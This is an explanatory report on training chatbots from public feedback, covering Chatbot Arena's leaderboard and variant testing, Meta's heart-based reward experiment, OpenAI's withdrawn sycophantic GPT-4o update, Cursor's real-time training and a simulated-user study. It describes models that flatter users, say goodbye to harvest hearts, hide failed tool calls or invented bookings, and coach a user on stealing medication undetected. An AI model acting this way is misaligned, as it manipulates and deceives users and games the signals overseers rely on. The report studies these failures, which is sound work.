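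OpenAI's study averaged fewer than 40 participants per country outside the US, and its cleaned dataset has about 17 people per prompt. PRISM's experiment with small panels suggests that groups of this size often choose badly for everyone else. OpenAI replies that it looked only for preferences that the whole crowd shared, which a small sample can detect more easily. This approach misses differences between countries, which OpenAI leaves to future research.

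Larger samples would not remove the bias of online panels. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behave, which could inflate agreement with a company's existing rules. The Anthropic study's screening questions may have had a similar effect. Recruiting in person is harder and has other problems. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions both online and in person, but speech recognition software struggled to transcribe Tagalog and other Filipino languages.

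OpenAI also invented the prompts to target parts of the Model Spec that people might dispute, so the 80% figure doesn't describe agreement across ordinary conversations. But concrete cases can reveal disagreement that is hidden by general principles like those Anthropic's participants voted on. Nearly everyone can support choosing the response "that has the most good qualities", the fourth principle in the public constitution, without agreeing on which response that is. Huang and colleagues report little polarisation in the votes and take this as a sign of common ground, but vague wording could produce the same result. They suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour next time.

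People's opinions may also be too unstable to build rules on. Many of the grant teams found that public views changed often, even from day to day, though some of this may be the kind of noise Ghafouri and colleagues describe. One remedy is to ask repeatedly. In the Collective Dialogues sessions, a clause calling for regular updates to the rules won 85% support on average, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a feedback mechanism the company is still investing in. The CoVal follow-up is also somewhat reassuring, because the criteria predicted the choices of new participants about as well as those of the people who had written them, so they reflected more than one group's views on one day.

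## Chatbot Arena: feedback from volunteers

In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena, the public website whose volunteers ranked models differently from PRISM's participants. The site has since become a company, first named LMArena and now Arena. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reports about 240,000 votes after the first months. By June 2026 visitors had submitted more than 10 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

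OpenAI, Meta and the academic researchers in the earlier cases recruited their raters. Arena's voters are volunteers who find the site themselves, and AI companies decide which unreleased models to show them.

### From votes to scores and training data

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees two answers without the models' names. The visitor can pick a winner, call a tie, mark both answers as bad, or continue the conversation before voting. The site reveals the names after the vote. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed 241,768 of these comparisons from 2024 and 2025. Visitors picked a winner in 68% of the English comparisons.

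The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, but it scores whole models instead of single answers and puts them on the Elo scale:

P(a voter prefers model A to model B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, but the gaps between leading models are far smaller. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes a September 2026 ranking in which the top model had 1507 points and the model in 22nd place had 1480. By the formula, voters would prefer the first to the 22nd only about 54% of the time, so a change of a few points can move a model many places.

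Companies also learn from the votes and prompts. A company that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt visitors send to that model, and the site shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models. The site also earns money from companies it ranks by selling them analyses of how visitors respond, a business Constantin puts at $100 million in annualised revenue. LMArena told visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release.

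### Who votes and what they ask

Caoui describes the voters as researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters. This is an informed impression, not a survey result. The public data identify voters only by an anonymous code and don't include their age or occupation.

In mid-2025, mathematics and coding made up about 17% of English comparisons on Chatbot Arena, against roughly 5% of conversations on ChatGPT. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

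The subject of a prompt affects which style wins. Caoui found that complex language helped an answer in mathematics and coding but hurt it in most requests for practical advice. A site with many programmers can therefore favour a style that suits programming, even if programmers and other people have the same tastes on any given task. Weighting the votes to match the subjects people ask about elsewhere would correct for this, but not for any difference in how programmers and other people judge practical advice.

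Arena's voters also judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this encourages sycophancy. Caoui found that voters preferred a positive tone, such as praise for an insightful question, to a neutral one, and disliked tentative answers. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%, and answers doubled in length. We would expect this if companies were training models to please such voters. But newer models had replaced many of the older ones, and companies could have changed their models' style for other reasons.

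### Private tests

Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model under code names and then choose which one to release. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers identified who had made each variant by asking the models, so they may have attributed some wrongly.

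Companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate, from how often models appeared, that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. All 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some models much more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while a model from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%.

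The operators dispute several of these findings in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They put the share of open models at 40.9% and say the study reported only 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, whose developers also publish the training code. The study's two categories of open models add up to 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

They also disagree about whether the private testing was secret. LMArena points out that in March 2024 it published rules for testing unreleased models, which any company could use. But it promised to state explicitly that companies may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules left this unclear.

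### Why the best of many variants scores too high

A score based on 3,000 votes depends partly on chance. If two models are equally good, the measured win rate will typically differ from 50% by about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 6 points on the Arena scale. Each score is unbiased on its own, but if a company tests several equally good variants and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be too high on average, by about 3 points with two variants, 9 with ten and 12 with 27.

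Singh and colleagues tested this on the site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replies that the margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlap, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from this kind of error.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on the assumed differences between the simulated variants. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which is close to the result of the calculation above, and says the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

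New votes, however, remove only the part of a variant's lead that came from luck. Suppose the 27 variants really differ in how much Arena's voters like them, typically by 15 points. The variant with the highest score will appear about 32 points better than the average variant, and about 28 of those points will be real. Those 28 points will remain however many people vote. LMArena considers this a good thing, because the site has helped the company find its best model.

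Whether it is good for a company to test many variants and publish only the best score depends on the voters. If they were a representative sample of users, the company would have found the variant that users like best. If they have unusual tastes, it may have found the one that best suits programmers and enthusiasts. Unusual voters would distort the ranking even if every company submitted a single model, but testing many variants lets a company search for whatever those voters like. A larger or more varied group of voters would reduce the distortion, but companies could still publish only their luckiest score. Publishing every score would expose this selection but would not make the voters more typical.

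### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the data give companies an advantage in training. They trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters on equal amounts of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to judge each model's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
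|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models had adapted to Arena without becoming better in general. LMArena objects that no human voted in this test, so it doesn't show a 112% gain on the site. ArenaHard rankings closely track the site's rankings, but that correlation comes from existing models and might not hold for one trained on Arena data.

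MMLU is also a weak check on general quality, because a multiple-choice test can't show whether people elsewhere would like the model's answers. The Arena data may simply have been better than the company's other data for teaching the model to hold a conversation. Training a fourth copy on conversations from a different service would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Repeated prompts add to the advantage of having recent data. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, it received 7.3% again, word for word, in January 2025.

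### The experimental Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" that was different from the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the company had customised this version "to optimize for human preference".

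LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version came 32nd when the site tested it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. The site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions at the time, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

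The episode shows how far apart two versions of a model can rank, but not how much of the gap came from style, because the versions may have differed in other ways. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's 27 private variants, so they could not tell how much Meta had gained by choosing among them.

### Correcting for style

The site's operators had been trying to separate style from content since 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, added four features to the scoring formula: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. In simplified form, with one feature,

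log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style difference)

where the style difference for length is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes a 20-word difference matter more between short answers than between long ones. The number γ, estimated from the votes, measures how much the feature helps an answer win, and what remains is the model's strength after allowing for style.

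Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation higher in relative length would therefore have about a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one, an advantage equivalent to 43 extra points on the Arena scale. The table shows how the correction changed some models' overall ranks.

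| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The correction can go too far, because a longer answer may actually be better. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which is both longer and more likely to be right. Randomly varying the style of answers while keeping their content the same would give a cleaner estimate of style's effect, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

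The first version of the correction ignored emojis and emotional tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added them. The correction also changes only the ranking, so a company that trains on the original votes will still train its model to favor longer answers unless it makes a similar correction.

### What the site has changed since

The site now has stricter rules about which model a score belongs to. If a company wants a score listed before release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site removes the model if the two differ. Since September 2025, the site has also marked the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after release, which addresses the part of a high score that is due to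 luck. It also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models they studied.

Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to limit private variants, suggesting three at a time, and to publish every score. The site has adopted neither proposal. Companies may still test multiple variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles. The rules reserve only 20% of comparisons for pairs of public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. The site says it adjusts its calculations so that showing some models more often doesn't bias their scores, but this doesn't even out how much data each company receives.

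Other changes affect which votes count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter, introduced in September 2025, that removes people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The site intends it to catch arbitrary votes, but like the filters discussed earlier, it could also remove people with unusual tastes. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from people who had come to chat with a single model and were then shown two answers. Their prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding, so including them may make the site's mix of prompts even less typical. These voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, and the site now corrects for both biases.

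In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of visitors' preferences. These rankings can apply past volunteers' preferences to models that none of them has judged.

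## Meta AI and ChatGPT: hearts and thumbs as training rewards

People visit Arena to compare models. Most chatbot users want something else, such as a recipe or company on a bad evening, and if they press a heart or a thumbs-up, they do so in passing. Companies can collect these reactions from millions of people at almost no cost. In 2025, Meta published a detailed experiment on using hearts as a training reward, and OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

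### Why Meta chose hearts

People who use Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold an answer to react with an emoji. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a reaction that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to lasting satisfaction, and they chose hearts. To test the link, they checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, after allowing for how much people had used the chatbot that day. The same difference in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds.

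The link between hearts and return visits doesn't show that answers that get hearts cause users to return. Someone who likes the chatbot from the first day is likely both to send hearts and to return.

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so a model could be right about 99.9% of the time by predicting that no message gets one. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts to 10% when they trained P[Love], a reward model that estimates the chance of a heart, using 100,000 messages with a heart and 900,000 without. This inflates the model's estimates, because the odds of a heart in the training data are about 111 times the real odds. The inflation matters little when the model is only used to find which of several answers scores highest.

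Raising the share of hearts can't change who sent them or why. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose companionship chats make up 5% of messages, and 1% of those messages get a heart, compared with 0.05% of all others. About half of all hearts would then come from companionship chats. Messages without a heart count as negative examples, including every good answer given to someone who never uses emojis.

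### Combining hearts with paid raters' judgments

Han and colleagues combined P[Love] with a helpfulness reward model, trained on paid annotators' preference comparisons, and a safety reward model, trained on annotators' judgments of harmful answers. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

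Each reward had its own set of prompts, and the prompts for the heart reward came from real conversations. The model wrote four answers to a prompt, the reward model picked the best, and training made answers like it more probable, with the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. Hearts are generally more frequent in companionship chats, but this gave none of the four answers an advantage because they all had the same prompt. An answer could still gain by resembling the messages that people send hearts to.

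Hearts also differ from ordinary comparisons because each one concerns a single answer. Han and colleagues tested the effect of this using Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. They kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons. This is encouraging, but the random choice ensured that good and bad answers came from the same mix of prompts. Answers with and without hearts come from different mixes, so a model trained on them can partly learn to recognise the kinds of conversation in which people send hearts.

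### The live test

Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The table also includes results from tests with fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
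| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version would have received about 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. The margin of error puts the smaller gain between roughly 1% and 19% and the larger between 19% and 37%. The true uncertainty is greater, because these ranges treat every prompt as independent, while one user may send dozens of hearts. Chance could therefore explain the smaller gain, but it is unlikely to explain the larger one.

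Han and colleagues report that helpfulness dropped by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages describe the drop poorly because only differences between reward scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the percentages and change nothing else. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

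Safety also declined slightly. People rarely react to a refusal with a heart, even when it is justified, so P[Love] sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Han and colleagues had little success filtering such cases out of the training data and relied on the safety reward to offset the problem.

### Warmth and early goodbyes

The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which had supplied many of the hearts in the training data.

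They also said goodbye more often. Users tend to send a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The person was probably thanking the chatbot for the conversation rather than reacting to the farewell itself. But P[Love] gave farewells high scores, and training makes any trait that goes with higher reward more common, whatever the reason for the connection.

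In one case, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The moderate version's goodbyes nearly tripled, and the premature farewell in reply to a greeting comes from Han and colleagues' comparison of that version with the baseline. Yet they report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, which differed from the moderate one by repeating its goodbyes.

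Goodbyes can account for only a small part of the extra hearts. If messages with "bye" kept drawing twice the average number, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, not 28%. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone. Some people surely enjoyed it, but others may have wanted a follow-up question more than encouragement, and nobody counted the hearts that a better question might have earned later in the conversation.

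### What a forecast of hearts can show

Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues tested whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new model. They took ten earlier models, none of them trained on hearts, and had P[Love] score their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had recorded when it tried those models on real users.

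With only ten models, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 is strong. P[Love] also ranked the three versions in the live test correctly. Before releasing a new model, Meta can therefore predict fairly well whether it will receive more hearts.

The correlation is between predicted and actual rates of heart reactions, so it doesn't show whether the new model will be better for its users. A model that flatters people could have high predicted and actual rates, which would make the correlation look even better. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. They recommend using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mostly measures positive tone.

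The link between hearts and return visits implies only a small gain in retention. If the first-day heart ratio means hearts per message, and if hearts cause people to stay, the aggressive version's increase from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, by Meta's estimate. Han and colleagues did not report how many people returned in the live test, and they list retention among the signals to explore next.

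### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model praised everything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

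OpenAI gave two explanations within about a week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI said this and other changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

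A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest answer leads by 0.6 points, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, ideal training produces a model that gives the honest answer more than 99% of the time in the first case and the flattering answer 88% of the time in the second. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

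### Why the tests missed it

The update did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of randomly chosen users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Users liked the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it stood out among the candidates because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

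The A/B test was not an independent check on the thumbs reward, because thumbs were one of its measures. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on thumbs will flatter more and then do well in the test. Meta's live test had the same limitation, but Han and colleagues also counted goodbyes and follow-up questions, and they read the answers.

OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

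The users in the A/B test may have been typical, despite the outcry after release. Someone who enjoys a compliment when rating a single answer may find the tenth tiresome, or lose trust after seeing a terrible business idea get the same praise. After the release, people could also compare answers online. But those who complained in public were also self-selected, so their anger doesn't show what most users thought.

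By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to change how it approves updates. It would consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or hallucination, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would revise how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

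### How much of the blame belongs to thumbs

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and had added more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company thought that each might have contributed to the shift once they were combined. It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company concluded more firmly that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. That conclusion implicates user feedback but doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

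Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. One of them was the late-March version that OpenAI restored, so the thumbs reward added in April can't explain that version's sycophancy.

In its first explanation, OpenAI said that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. A Wall Street Journal passage, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, credits much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on user signals. These signals came from head-to-head comparisons, shown in ChatGPT millions of times a day, in which users chose the answer they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning.

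To measure how much the thumbs reward contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the April version without it and keep everything else the same. OpenAI reported no such comparison in either of its explanations. Meta's experiment did isolate the reward, since its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that user reactions can change a model's behaviour, even though the GPT-4o episode was far more visible.

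Both companies' models became warmer, but Meta's steered conversations toward an end, while OpenAI's testers found theirs too eager to continue. Meta's users sent hearts at goodbyes, so training rewarded goodbyes. OpenAI has not said when its users press thumbs. The company also chose among candidate versions partly by how often people came back, which may have favoured a model that kept them talking. Training on user feedback can therefore push a model either to end conversations or to prolong them, depending on which reaction a company records and when people tend to give it.

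### The case for user signals

Han and colleagues started from a real weakness of paid raters, who follow guidelines that researchers write. A model trained on the raters' judgments, such as InstructGPT, therefore learns what the researchers think users should want. Users also know things that raters can't, such as why they asked and whether the advice worked. OpenAI still considers thumbs useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

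This argument also affects how one might read Meta's helpfulness scores, which are based on annotators' judgments. If annotators' priorities differ from users', a model that moves closer to users' preferences should score somewhat lower with annotators, and the drop from 1.53 to 1.28 would partly reflect this disagreement. Neither hearts nor helpfulness scores can show which group is right about a given answer. Asking users a week later whether the conversation had helped would be more informative.

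But even if users' priorities should count for more than annotators', hearts may be a poor record of those priorities. People who send a heart to a kind farewell aren't asking for more farewells. Users also send hearts to only 0.1% of messages, so hearts leave out nearly everything users think. Han and colleagues accept part of this and describe hearts as a practical proxy for satisfaction, not a direct measure.

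Evidence from Anthropic suggests that thumbs ratings can also conflict with users' interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 exchanges that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead to actions the user doesn't really endorse. Examples include Claude confirming a user's theory of persecution and writing every message the user sends in a romance. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation.

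Ratings fell only when people noticed the harm. Conversations scored well below average when someone had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of regret, but above average when someone appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask to hear that they are right may also be easier to please than people who want a broken program fixed, whatever the chatbot does.

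Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The preference model therefore did not show the clear preference for disempowering answers that raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not protect against such answers either.

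### What companies have done since

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details. The same month, it released GPT-5 and reported, in the model's system card, "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy.

OpenAI also said that it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but the withdrawn version of GPT-4o had done well on this measure, so return visits don't reliably distinguish usefulness from flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the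 end of the year.

Altman followed in early December with a "code red" memo, reported by the Wall Street Journal and summarised by AP, in which he called for better speed, reliability and personalisation. According to the passage quoted by ziyunli, he also referred to user signals in the memo. This suggests that OpenAI had not given them up, but it doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gives them in training.

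Meta has published more. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict five kinds of user reaction, including hearts, thumbs and whether the person wrote back within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

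- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model can score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the answer.
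- The reward model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user sounded earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues therefore made paid annotators' preferences the main reward. They kept two of the predictions, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, only as extra scores when selecting answers for the model to imitate. This limits the damage because the model learns from a fixed set of selected answers, so training can't keep finding new ways to raise the score.

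Using paid annotators was not enough to make the reward safe. The 12th version beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, according to the reward model, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. It barely changed how many real users engaged with the characters, and it reduced how much they engaged by 2.9%. It also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues blame excessive optimisation against the reward model in general, not thumbs feedback in particular. They now treat a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

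Meta still uses user behaviour to decide which model is better, since its stated goal is engagement and it A/B tests each version. Annotators also ranked answers by how engaging they were. Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. A company that replaces user reactions with paid raters may still see its models become warmer if it asks the raters to favour engaging answers.

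Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, by contrast trains directly on what its users do. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of the company's coding model every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether someone keeps a piece of code is probably a better measure of its quality than a heart is of a conversation's quality, because bad code tends to fail.

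Cursor's model still found loopholes, including one created by the company's choice of which data to keep. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures disappeared from the training data. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures.

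Cursor's model also learned to ask too many clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs feedback had the opposite effect and discouraged such questions. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that people with work to do will expose such tricks quickly. This is more likely with a programmer waiting for an edit than with someone seeking reassurance from a chatbot.

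## A simulated training loop with a few vulnerable users

Someone looking for reassurance may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot answer that harms them, and a company that trains its chatbot on these ratings would then get more such answers. Testing this on people in distress would be costly and probably unethical. Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users instead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which was published at a conference in 2025. The main model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 that Meta had already trained to be safe.

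### How the loop works

Each round of the experiment had four steps:

1. The model talked with a large number of simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. Training made answers like those in the first group more probable and answers like those in the second less so. The updated model then began the next round.

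The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training continued in rounds until ratings stopped rising.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations across four settings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users in three of them. GPT-4o-mini simulated the users in the advice setting because Llama wasn't realistic enough there.

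| Setting | Scenarios | Opening situations | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the urge and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | 4 | 12,800 | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To invent a successful booking, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
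| Advice | 8 | 25,600 | Getting the user to try something risky, which the user then enjoyed | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | 4 | 12,800 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree with even the most extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model's reply described this as a temporary loan and gave advice on avoiding detection. Before training, the model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

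### When only 2% of users reward harm

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This is plausible for bookings, where users cannot see that the tool has failed, but much less so for therapy, where many people would rate a difficult truth above flattery. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the model validated their harmful urges, while the others gave high ratings when it advised against them.

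The model could see a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot with memory keeps from earlier conversations. The profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other profiles described independent people.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful urges. It behaved normally with the other 98%. Varying the share of gameable users barely changed how harmfully the model treated them.

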